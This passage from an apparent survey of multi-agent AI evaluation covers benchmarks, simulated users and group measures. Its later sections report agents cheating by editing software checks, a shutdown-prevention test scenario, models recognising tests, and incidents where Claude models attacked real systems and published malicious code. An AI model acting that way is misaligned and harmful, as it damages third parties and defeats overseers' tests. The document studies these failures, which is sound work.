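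Focal players could get a high main score by harvesting all the berries and leaving the cleaning to others. Both papers therefore propose secondary measures for judging whether agents are suitable for practical use. One is the background players' average reward, which evaluators can use to check whether the focal players' arrival harms them. Another is the inequality among the background players' rewards, which shows whether the harm or benefit falls on a few of them.

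#### Majority, minority and copies

Leibo and colleagues compare the problem to one faced by a company making self-driving cars, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Melting Pot covers both situations. In *resident* mode, focal players outnumber background players, and the test is usually whether the focal players keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. In *visitor* mode, background players are the majority, and a focal player may have to learn their conventions by watching them.

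The 2021 version also has a *universalization* mode, in which copies of a single agent fill every place. A car that always lets others go first might do well as a visitor, but a junction full of such cars would come to a standstill. This mode does not test how agents cope with strangers, because there are none, but Leibo and colleagues find it useful for diagnosing failures. Scores in resident mode should also be interpreted with care, because they depend heavily on how the agents get on with their own group.

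In the 2021 experiments, agents trained to maximise the group's reward often did worse in new situations than agents trained to maximise their own. This may be because agents that share a reward seldom meet selfish players in training. Leibo and colleagues note that agents can do well in the test only if their training included behaviour like that of the background players.

#### What followed

The 2021 suite had over 80 test scenarios. Version 2.0 has over 250, on more than 50 substrates, and allows players to have different roles. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes how a contest based on version 2.0 put different games on one scale, where 1 matches the best baseline agent and 0 the worst. How good a score of 1 is therefore depends on how good the best baseline is.

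Some later work leaves out the test scenarios with unfamiliar players. *CoDreamer* (2024), which studies communication between cooperating agents, trains and evaluates them only on the original games. That suits its purpose, but its results do not show how the agents would do with unfamiliar players. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) tests language-model agents instead, through a contest in situations where the players' interests partly conflict. Several of Melting Pot's creators worked on it.

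### The same planner in different traffic

BehaviorBench, the driving test by Distelzweig and colleagues, shows how much it can help an agent to be tested with actors like those it trained with. One of its planners learned by *self-play*, in which copies of it drove all the cars in the simulation, for 100 billion steps in total. The researchers then tested it in eight kinds of traffic, in 1,000 busy scenes from recordings of real roads. They did the same with other planners, including PDM, which follows hand-written rules, and SMART, which imitates human drivers.

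| Surrounding traffic | Self-play planner: at-fault collisions | PDM: at-fault collisions | Self-play planner: score | SMART: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play planner | 0.5% | 0.9% | 59.5 | 33.3 |
| Aggressive | 0.9% | 0.6% | 58.4 | 34.9 |
| Mixed styles | 3.1% | 1.1% | 51.5 | 29.5 |
| Normal | 3.4% | 0.7% | 54.1 | 33.2 |
| Rule-based (Intelligent Driver Model) | 4.0% | 1.7% | 46.7 | 27.7 |
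| SMART | 4.6% | 1.0% | 48.5 | 36.2 |
| Cautious | 5.9% | 1.0% | 44.3 | 21.5 |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% | 3.1% | 38.8 | 37.7 |

The self-play planner caused a collision in 0.5% of scenes when it drove among copies of itself. The rate was eight times as high in rule-based traffic and almost twelve times as high in cautious traffic. It was highest among replayed cars, partly because those cars could not react.

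PDM also collided more often among rule-based and replayed cars, but its rate rose only from 0.9% to at most 3.1%. Most of the self-play planner's increase therefore seems to come from having learned to expect other cars to drive as it does, rather than from the unfamiliar traffic being harder. PDM's low collision rates involve a trade-off, since it reached its goal in only 17% to 35% of scenes.

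Longer training did not steadily reduce the self-play planner's collision rate in rule-based traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues tested the planner at several stages of its training. At every stage, it had hardly any collisions when driving among copies of itself, but its collision rate in rule-based traffic was about ten times as high.

The choice of traffic also changes the gap between the planners. The self-play planner leads SMART by 26 points among copies of itself, but by only about one point among replayed human drivers. SMART learned from human driving and gets its best score in that traffic.

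All five planners in the study scored lower among cautious cars than in any other reactive traffic, including the aggressive cars. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that cautious cars get in the way of a planner that can't negotiate a path past them. The aggressive cars also came from self-play, with only a small penalty for collisions, and the self-play planner may have coped with them because they drive much as it does. An evaluator looking for the worst case should test several kinds of traffic and not assume that the most hostile is the most difficult.

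### Negotiating with a copy, a rival or a person

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in negotiation exercises adapted from business school courses. It paired models with copies of themselves and with other models, and it also paired GPT-5 with students. Each side has a private walk-away value, which is what it gets if there is no deal. Each side is scored on its share of the *total pie*, which is the value a deal adds beyond the two walk-away values combined.

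Pairing a model with itself tests whether two copies reach a good deal together. It can't show who is the stronger bargainer, because one copy's gain is the other's loss. In a job-offer exercise covering salary, location and other terms, 23 pairs of students averaged 87.4% of the highest possible combined value. Pairs of GPT-5 reached 96.0%, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.0%, significantly less than the students.

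Claude Opus 4.5 came first against other models in a similar job-offer exercise. The two results are compatible because this one measures Claude's share of the value and the previous one measures the total value created. A model may be good at claiming value and poor at creating it, so a criterion for negotiators has to specify the measure as well as the partner.

Results against other models may also not carry over to people. Zhu and colleagues gave the models extra software for tracking the negotiation and planning each round, and GPT-5 then had the highest estimated skill of the 13 models in the second job-offer exercise. But in 40 sessions against students who had just been coached for this kind of negotiation, it won an average of 46.2% of the pie, and the students won 53.8%. This difference could be due to chance, so it does not show that the students were better, but it does show that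 the top-ranked model may not beat trained people. GPT-5 did better when negotiating the price of a property, where it won 60.3% of the pie in 68 sessions.

### Correcting for role and opponent

In a *round robin*, every agent meets every other. Bergemann and colleagues paired five models as buyer and seller in all 25 combinations, including each model with itself. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 items, for 15,000 negotiations in total. The opponent made a large difference. o3 won 88.4% of the available gain when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7% when selling to a copy of itself.

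When agents have met different opponents or played different roles, their raw averages are not comparable. Zhu and colleagues correct for this with a formula that predicts how two negotiators will divide the pie:

expected share of side 1 = logistic(*s*₁ − *s*₂ + *f* + *r*)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the skills of the two models, and logistic(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The term *r* is the advantage of side 1's role, and *f* is the effect of speaking first, added if side 1 speaks first and subtracted if side 2 does. A computer finds the values that best fit all the negotiations at once. Because the formula subtracts the opponent's skill, winning half the pie from a strong model raises a model's estimated skill more than winning half from a weak one.

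In an exercise about the price of a contractor's job, the estimates were *r* = 0.477 and *f* = −0.158, so one role had an advantage and speaking first was a disadvantage. GPT-5's skill was 0.460 and Claude Opus 4.5's was −0.318. In the better role and speaking second, GPT-5 could expect:

logistic(0.778 + 0.158 + 0.477) = 80%

If the agent had the worse role and spoke first, its expected result against the same opponent would be only 54%. With a pass mark of 60%, whether it passed would depend on its role and the speaking order. Including these two effects reduced the squared error in predicting unseen results by about 16%.

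The formula assumes that a role helps every model equally, but Bergemann and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 came third of five as a buyer and last as a seller. If an agent will mostly buy, its score as a buyer is more useful than a combined rank.

### Circular rankings

A ranking by skill also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This is false in rock-paper-scissors. Melting Pot includes a version in which players gather rocks, paper or scissors and then challenge each other. A player who always gathers paper beats one who always gathers rocks but loses to one who always gathers scissors, so that player has no fixed place in a ranking.

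Suppose the pass mark is to win more games than you lose, and the population is 60% rock players, 20% paper players and 20% scissors players. Ignoring ties, the results are:

| Agent | Wins | Losses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 20% | 20% | Fail |
| Always paper | 60% | 20% | Pass |
| Always scissors | 20% | 60% | Fail |

If other developers respond by switching to paper until 60% of the population plays it, scissors passes and paper fails, even though none of the three agents has changed. A developer could also make an agent pass by entering many copies of an opponent it beats.

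A single skill number for each agent can't show that three agents beat one another in a circle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If they play one another equally often, the rating formula must rate them equally and predict an even result for every pairing, although one side always wins. Evaluators can detect this by publishing the result of each pairing alongside the ranking.

It also matters here whether an agent is judged by its average or its worst-case result. An agent that picks rock, paper or scissors at random breaks even against every opponent in the long run, so nobody can exploit it and no agent has a better worst case. But it only breaks even against opponents who always pick rock, whom an observant agent would beat with paper.

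Where the task allows it, a pass mark based on an absolute result avoids some of these problems. An example is "wins at least 40% of the available gain from these five sellers". This mark does not depend on how other buyers do, but it does depend on the sellers, so they have to stay the same.

### Fixed, varied and adaptive opponents

The main argument for fixed opponents is that they make scores comparable. If this year's agent and last year's face the same opponents, a higher score is evidence of a better agent. Fixed opponents also help explain why an agent falls short. TERMS-Bench can separate the causes of an agent's shortfall only because its opponents follow known formulas. Bergemann and colleagues trained smaller models against a single fixed opponent, GPT-4.1, partly because the task then stays the same while the model learns. They also wanted to avoid two learning agents converging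 on a poor way of playing.

An agent trained against one opponent may overfit, learning that opponent's quirks instead of the general skill. Bergemann and colleagues recommend more diverse opponents for future training. Testing with a fixed opponent can also give an unrepresentative score, since a support agent's score may change when only the model playing the customer changes.

One-on-one tests, even with several opponents, can miss the effect of competition. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulates a freight market with nine negotiating programs on each side. Shippers, who need goods moved, negotiate with all the carriers at once. A matching procedure then pairs shippers with carriers, so a carrier can agree on a price and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

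One carrier program had trained only in negotiations without rivals. It got a job 62% of the time in a balanced market, 84% when carriers were scarce and only 16% when shippers were scarce. When carriers were scarce, it also earned more than each of its eight rivals. A similar program trained against rivals got a job at least 92% of the time in every market, but at much lower prices. Even when shippers were scarce, the two programs earned about the same on average ($41 per negotiation for the first and $36 for the second, counting lost jobs as zero). The program trained against rivals would therefore do better on a criterion based on getting jobs, but not on one based on earnings. None of the nine programs led in every market and role.

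An *adaptive* opponent changes its behaviour to find the agent's weaknesses. The attacking car in CARS does this when it steers towards the tested car, and Petri's auditor does it when it goes back and tries another approach. Such opponents are good at finding failures that a fixed set would miss. But each agent then faces a different test, so failure counts are a poor basis for comparing agents unless every agent faces the same adaptive method with the same number of attempts. Even then, surviving shows only that this method found no weakness in the time allowed.

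Evaluators can combine the approaches. A published panel of fixed opponents gives scores that remain comparable over the years. A second panel, which developers never see and evaluators replace from time to time, shows whether an agent has only learned to handle the opponents on the first. A buying agent, for example, might be required to capture at least 50% of the available gain on average across the published sellers, and at least 30% against every seller on the hidden panel.

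## Whether simulated actors stand in for real ones

If an agent will deal with the public, the simulated actors in its tests should keep to their scripts and also behave as people would in the same position. Using a variety of simulated actors doesn't help if they all differ from people in the same way.

A simulated actor can follow its script without behaving as a real person would. Suppose the customer in a phone-support test has instructions to reveal facts only when asked, and the phone stopped working after falling in the bath. Most people would mention the bath straight away. A simulated customer that takes its instructions literally may never mention it, and the agent then fails because of an obstacle it would rarely meet outside the test. An actor that follows its script can also make the task too easy. If the customer supplies a name, postcode and order number in the first message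 and agrees to every proposal, an agent may pass but be unable to cope with a customer who just types "it's broken". If the validity conditions only require the actor to follow its script, both runs count as valid.

A simulated actor can also sound human but ignore its script. Kantharuban and Mueller tested a program that writes personas to make simulated customers talk more like people. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer, the personas made it harder for a judge model to tell the customer from a person. But the agent's success rate fell from 40% to 27%, further from the 61% it achieved with people. The simulated customer caused 88% of the failures.

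Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, tried to make simulated customers difficult while keeping them to a script. The customers request services that don't exist, go off topic, lose their temper or send half-finished messages. A tracker records which parts of the task each customer has communicated and, if the customer tries to leave early, makes sure the rest is communicated too. Agents did worse with these customers than with cooperative ones, even though they eventually supplied everything the task required. The designers chose how difficult each customer would be, so the results show how agents handle such people but not how often they will meet them.

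### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with real people on all 165 retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. They recruited 451 adults in the United States, in three groups that each covered all the tasks. The participants read a customer's instructions, chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2 and answered a survey. Thirty-one language models also played the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

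The simulated customers were wordier, more polite and more accommodating. GPT-4o is a typical example:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues counted these features by matching words and patterns, so the figures are rough, but the transcripts show the same difference. To return an air purifier, one person gave his details as "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three. In an airline task, a person responded to the agent's mistake with "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. When it emerged that one reservation was for a different trip, GPT-4o apologised but still asked the agent to add three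 bags to it.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as the customer, with a highest success rate of 77.8%. With a pass mark of 70%, the agent would pass with some simulated customers but fail with people.

By contrast, the agent did worse with four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions. Results from Kantharuban and Mueller support that explanation for one of the four, UserLM, which caused 75% of the failures in its runs. A low success rate for the agent is therefore not evidence that a simulator is realistic.

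The human figure is also an imperfect reference. The participants were playing a part and had no real purifier to return. Zhou and colleagues also screened the conversations with a language model and kept only those it classified as showing proper role-play and careful survey answers. Screening probably raised the human success rate, so the gap might be wider with ordinary customers.

#### Similar manner and similar results

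Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of resemblance into an index from 0 to 100. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

One of the six measures is the difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. The difference is calculated within each of five bands of task difficulty and then averaged, with more weight given to bands with more tasks. Between groups of people, the average difference was 8.1 percentage points. It was almost as small, at 9.6 points, when GPT-4o simulated the customers, although GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity of style. GPT-5.1 scored 88.1 for reacting like a person when something goes wrong, but its difference in success rates was 17.2 points.

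An evaluator who uses simulated customers to predict an agent's success rate with real ones should compare the two rates, because a simulated customer can sound realistic and still produce a different rate. Even when the rates match for a group of tasks, the simulation may be wrong about individual tasks, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

Prompting may not make simulated users match real ones. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. In a trial on 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the difference between results with simulated and real users grew from 18 to 29 points.

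#### Kinder ratings

Some tests also ask the simulated user to rate the agent. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 complete the participants' survey for the same conversations. Its ratings of overall performance were about 0.7 points higher than people's on a scale from 1 to 5, and its ratings of how human the agent seemed were 1.1 points higher on a three-point scale. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

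People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check of the database. They judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of the runs that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either judgment can be wrong. A customer can't see the database, so they may not notice that the agent changed the wrong item, while the check can pass a run in which the agent correctly refused a request and the customer got nothing. The survey is better evidence of the customer's experience, and the database is better evidence of what the agent did.

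### Changing the model behind the user

Simulators also differ from one another. *Lost in Simulation* kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the customer. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) did the same with GPT-5.5 as the agent on 516 everyday digital tasks, such as shopping and sending email.

| Test | Model playing the user | Agent's success rate |
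|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| τ-bench retail | GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| τ-bench retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| τ-bench retail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |
| AppWorld-UL | GPT-4.1 | 39.2% |
| AppWorld-UL | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% |
| AppWorld-UL | GPT-5 | 44.5% |

Chen and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.2 points across their three AppWorld-UL simulators and conclude that the choice of simulator hardly matters. The same calculation gives 3.5 points for the four simulated retail customers, and the range is 5.3 points in AppWorld-UL and 8.9 in retail. The simulator therefore mattered less in AppWorld-UL, but the difference between the two settings is smaller than that conclusion suggests. All three AppWorld-UL simulators came from OpenAI, while the retail simulators came from three developers, so more varied models might have produced a wider range in AppWorld-UL.

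The design of the user probably explains much of the remaining difference. In τ-bench, the customer opens and ends the conversation and decides what to reveal and when. In AppWorld-UL, the agent starts with a written instruction and contacts the user only if it needs to. The model playing the user has a short list of questions and answers, and it decides whether the agent's question matches one on the list. In one task, the agent must attach a workout note to an email and finds two. If it asks which one to attach, the user picks the note about motivation. If the agent's question isn't on the list, the user deflects, for example by telling the agent to decide for itself. Most tasks have only one to three listed questions, so the simulator has few chances to affect the result.

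The user's information still matters. GPT-5.5's success rate rose to 78.1% when it had all the answers from the start, and fell to 12.8% when the user refused to give any. These two figures measure only task completion, while the success rates in the table also require the agent to have asked the right questions.

Chen and colleagues checked 312 of the simulated user's replies by hand and judged that only 4 differed from what a person with the same knowledge would have said. This is good evidence that the simulated user kept to its script, but weaker evidence of realism, because a real person knows more than what is on the list, may forget some of it, and might object to being asked. Chen and colleagues report no runs with human users. A tightly limited simulated user is good for comparing agents, since a difference in scores is more likely to come from the agents. Evaluators still need some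 runs with people to predict how an agent will do with the public.

### Which people

A simulator can match one group of people and misrepresent another. *Lost in Simulation* also tested GPT-4o as the agent with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers chose 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty, defined by how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. They took three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five, so the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design.

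| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average difference from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The last column averages the differences at each level of difficulty, so it can be large even when the overall rates agree. The simulator's overall rate almost exactly matches the rate for speakers of Standard American English, but is about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between the two dialect groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although that age group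 included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries could be due to chance.

With US participants as a whole, the agent solved 30.8% of the tasks that it had never solved with the simulator. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that solves a task one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks were hard rather than impossible. Selection less easily explains why the agent succeeded in only 39.0% of runs with people on tasks it had solved 60% of the time with the simulator. However, there were only three tasks at each success level, so one unusual task could make a large difference.

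A pass mark of 45% would hide the gap between the dialect groups, because the agent would narrowly pass with US participants overall, at 45.2%. A minimum for each group would reveal the gap, but evaluators would need enough people from each group to measure it.

### Removing failures that were not the agent's

A simulated success rate may differ from the human one because the conversations are easier or harder, or because the customer and the software spoil a different number of runs. Kantharuban and Mueller tried to separate these causes using 483 conversations from Zhou and colleagues' human study. They removed the failures attributed to the customer or the test environment, from the human and simulated runs alike, and calculated:

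adjusted success rate = successes / (successes + failures caused by the agent)

With people, the agent succeeded in 61% of runs. Based on the published shares, roughly 20 of every 100 runs failed because of the agent, 8 because of the customer and 11 because of the environment, for example when a conversation reached the turn limit. The adjusted rate excludes the customer and environment failures, so it is 61 / (61 + 20), or 75%.

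| Customer | Success rate | Gap from people | Adjusted success rate | Adjusted gap from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | – | 75% | – |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 70% | +9 | 81% | +6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | −21 | 53% | −22 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 40% | −21 | 84% | +9 |
| UserLM | 22% | −39 | 70% | −5 |

The adjusted rate equals the original rate divided by the share of runs that remain. If 20% of the runs were removed from both groups, rates of 61% and 40% would become 76% and 50%, and the gap would grow from 21 to 26 points. When the simulated rate is lower, the gap therefore narrows only if the simulator loses a much larger share of its runs than people do. Llama lost about 25% and people about 19%, which was not quite enough to narrow the gap. UserLM lost 69%, so its gap almost closed.

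Gemini made few mistakes as the customer, but the figures imply that nearly half of its runs were classed as environment failures. Excluding those runs made the agent look better with Gemini than with people, when it had looked worse before. Whether Gemini is too hard or too easy a customer therefore depends on whether environment failures count. A conversation may reach the turn limit because the simulated customer kept it going, and blaming the environment then hides a fault in the simulator.

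Kantharuban and Mueller warn that the adjusted rates come from separately selected samples. Long tasks give a customer more chances to make a mistake, so the runs that remain are probably easier than average, especially for a simulator that makes many mistakes. UserLM's 70% is based on fewer than a third of its runs. A fairer comparison would use only tasks for which both the person and the simulator produced a valid run.

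The adjusted rate is the better basis for judging the agent. A company estimating how many calls will succeed should use the unadjusted human rate, because its real customers will also hang up early and give wrong order numbers.

### Agents that notice the test

An unrealistic actor can also reveal to the agent that it is in a test. The agent may then behave better than usual because it expects someone to check, or worse because it concludes that nobody can be hurt. Either way, its behavior in the test poorly predicts what it will do with real people.

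*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how easy such tests are to recognise. The tests came from Petri, in which an auditor model invents the situation and plays the user. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri test and one from real use, and had to pick out the test. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs the judge got wrong, which would be 50% if it were only guessing.

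In the main experiment, the agent had to fix a bug in a program. No honest fix could pass one of the software checks, and the user told the agent not to edit the checks. The realism win rate was 4.6% when the auditor made up all the material and 32.8% when the auditor could borrow system prompts, tool definitions and code from real projects.

The agent, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated about as often in the more realistic tests. This is mildly reassuring, but the tests were still recognisable more often than not, and an agent might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain that a situation is real. The win rate also measures what a judge can tell by comparing two complete transcripts, whereas the agent sees only its own conversation up to the current moment.

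Real material helped much less when the situation itself was suspicious. In a scenario where the agent learned that it would be shut down and could prevent it, adding real material left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. Real conversations can look staged too. When Kissane and colleagues had the judge compare pairs of real transcripts, it tended to judge the ones with harmful requests to be tests. Evaluators may therefore be unable to build a test of a dangerous situation that an agent reliably believes is real, and an agent may mistake a real emergency for a test.

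### Real systems taken for simulated ones

An agent that mistakes real systems for simulated ones can harm people outside the test. In 2026, Claude models attacked real organisations during security exercises that asked them to break into a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false belief that the systems were part of the exercise.

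In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from points in the middle of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model continued even after learning that its target was a real person unconnected with the exercise.

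An agent's belief that the other actors are simulated should excuse its behavior only if a competent agent would have believed the same on that evidence, and if the agent changes course when the evidence changes. Mythos 5 met neither condition, even though the prompt was misleading. Evaluators can check the second condition by replaying the run with different evidence, as Anthropic did.

Such replays are themselves simulations, and models may behave differently if they notice this. In Anthropic's replica of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training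 or because they notice the test.

A conduct criterion can require the agent to treat anyone outside the task's stated scope as real, whatever the agent believes. An agent that mistakes a simulated bystander for a real one loses some time or fails an exercise, while the consequences of the opposite mistake fall on someone else.

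## Scoring effects that arise from the interaction

When several actors share a simulation, it can go wrong through *emergent effects*, which are properties of the joint run that no single actor's actions show on their own. For example, two cars meet at a narrow bridge and each waits for the other, so neither crosses. Four shops gradually reach the same high price without communicating. One agent misreads a date, a second copies the error into a contract, and a third pays the wrong invoice. A reviewer with the right answer gives it up because two colleagues disagree.

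An ordinary bad outcome is visible in one actor's record. If a support agent refunds the wrong customer, its tool-call log shows the mistake. The log of one car at the bridge shows only a car giving way, which is usually good driving. The misread date is a mixed case, because the misreading is an ordinary error but the failure of two more agents to catch it as they handled the date is emergent. In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar risk in company software, where agents that plan, retrieve, write and format may each behave correctly alone but produce unexpected results together.

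In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had language models run four competing firms that set prices simultaneously for 200 periods and could not communicate. Each unit costs 1.00 to make. If each firm chooses its best price given the others' prices, all four charge about 1.33 and earn 0.08 per period. A single owner of all four would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 from each. By Lee's demand formula, a firm that charges 2.05 while its rivals charge 1.33 earns only 0.02, so the higher price is a mistake unless the others charge it too.

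### Measuring the whole group

A *group measure* gives one number for everyone in the run, such as total welfare, inequality or the share of runs that end in failure. Lee uses a collusion index:

collusion index = (average profit − 0.08) / (0.20 − 0.08)

The score is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. Lee ran 11 combinations of four cheap models, 20 times each. Markets scored 0.79 when all four firms used Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 when they used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 0.24 when they used DeepSeek's Flash model.

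Prices in the markets run by GPT-5 nano drifted above the monopoly level and were the worst for customers. Customers stopped buying, so these markets captured none of the monopoly profit, and an evaluator using only the profit index would have judged them competitive. Lee therefore also reports an index based on price, on which any price above 2.05 scores more than 1.

A measure based on customers has the opposite gap. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a market simulated by Microsoft in which some agents order meals or hire contractors for customers and others respond on behalf of the businesses. The group measure is the customers' total utility. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice its average price, and the customer's utility is that value minus the price paid. A customer who pays $10 for a meal that usually costs $12 therefore gains $14, but loses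 $10 if the restaurant lacks the live music they asked for, because the order is then worth nothing.

When the search tool always returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. With ordinary search in a market of 100 customers and 300 restaurants, lengthening the list of results from 3 to 100 cut the total by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

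The agents also took the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases. Across a market, this bias rewards businesses for replying quickly instead of being good or cheap, even though accepting a decent first offer looks harmless in any single purchase. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would race to reply faster, but they observed only the bias, because their simulated businesses did not learn from experience.

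The total leaves out the businesses' income. If a customer pays $12 instead of $10 for the same meal, the total falls by $2 even though the restaurant gains $2. Leaving out that income is right for judging shopping agents, but anyone who wants to know whether the market works for everybody would have to count both sides.

#### A score for balanced deals

AgenticPay, a test by Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, does count both sides. It has 160 negotiation tasks, such as agreeing the rent, lease length and other terms for a flat. Let *r*_b be the buyer's gain and *r*_s the seller's gain, each as a share of the largest total gain that any deal could give. The quality of a deal is 4·*r*_b·*r*_s, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the deal wastes nothing and both sides gain equally. With the published settings, a valid deal in round *t* scores:

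GlobalScore = 0.99^(*t*−1) × (20 + 80 × 4·*r*_b·*r*_s)

BuyerScore has the same form, with *r*_b in place of the quality term. For deals in the first round, the formulas give:

| Deal | *r*_b | *r*_s | 4·*r*_b·*r*_s | GlobalScore | BuyerScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 100 | 60 |
| Buyer bargains well | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 71.2 | 84 |
| Buyer takes everything | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 20 | 100 |
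| Buyer gives way | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 71.2 | 36 |
| Even split, a fifth wasted | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 71.2 | 52 |

Suppose the buyer is the agent under test. If it bargains its share up from 0.5 to 0.8, its BuyerScore rises by 24 points and its GlobalScore falls by almost 29. A buyer that accepts any offer gets a GlobalScore of 71.2 with a greedy seller and 100 with a seller that offers an even split, so it gains almost 29 points from the seller's generosity. An evaluator also can't tell from the score of 71.2 whether the deal was lopsided or wasteful.

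GlobalScore makes sense when the evaluator cares about the buyer and seller as a pair, as would a mediator, a company whose agents sit on both sides of a deal, or a platform that wants its users to come back. For an agent that bargains for one client, BuyerScore or SellerScore is the right measure. Liu and colleagues have the same model play buyer and seller, so their GlobalScores measure how a model deals with copies of itself.

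The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a GlobalScore of only 42.3, although just 0.6% of its negotiations timed out. Its deals captured 67% of the possible gain on average. If it had split that gain evenly every time, it would have scored roughly 53, so uneven splits lowered its score by about 11 points and waste accounted for most of the shortfall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest share of deals with almost no waste (21.2%), but fewer than half of those were also balanced. Evaluators can avoid the need for this calculation by reporting the total gain and the split separately.

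### Comparing runs with and without the agent

A group measure does not show which member made the difference. To find out what the agent under test contributed, evaluators can run the same scenario again with a baseline in its place:

external effect = the others' result with the agent − the others' result with the baseline

The others' result can be any measure of how they fare, such as the background players' average reward in Melting Pot.

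Lee's market provides an example. Suppose all four firms charge 2.05, and the agent under test, which runs one of them, cuts its price to 1.50. The baseline would have stayed at 2.05. For that one period, before the rivals can respond, the demand formula gives:

| | With the baseline | With the agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own profit | 0.201 | 0.342 | +0.141 |
| Total profit of the three rivals | 0.603 | 0.236 | −0.367 |
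| Customers' benefit | 0.360 | 0.595 | +0.235 |

(The last row uses the standard measure of consumer benefit for this type of demand.)

The agent gains 0.141 and its rivals lose 0.367, more than twice as much. A limit on harm to rivals would fail this agent for bringing down a high price, which is what competition is supposed to do. If customers are included, the net effect on everyone other than the agent is −0.132, a loss slightly smaller than the agent's gain. Evaluators therefore have to decide beforehand whose gains and losses to count. Customers are easy to overlook in a simulation like this one, which represents them only by a formula.

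The choice of baseline matters as much. If the baseline would have cut the price to 1.33, the rivals would have earned only 0.142 in total, so the agent's price of 1.50 has an external effect on them of +0.094. The same price harms them by the other comparison. A reference agent is usually the best baseline, because the effect then shows how the agent's behaviour differs from competent behaviour.

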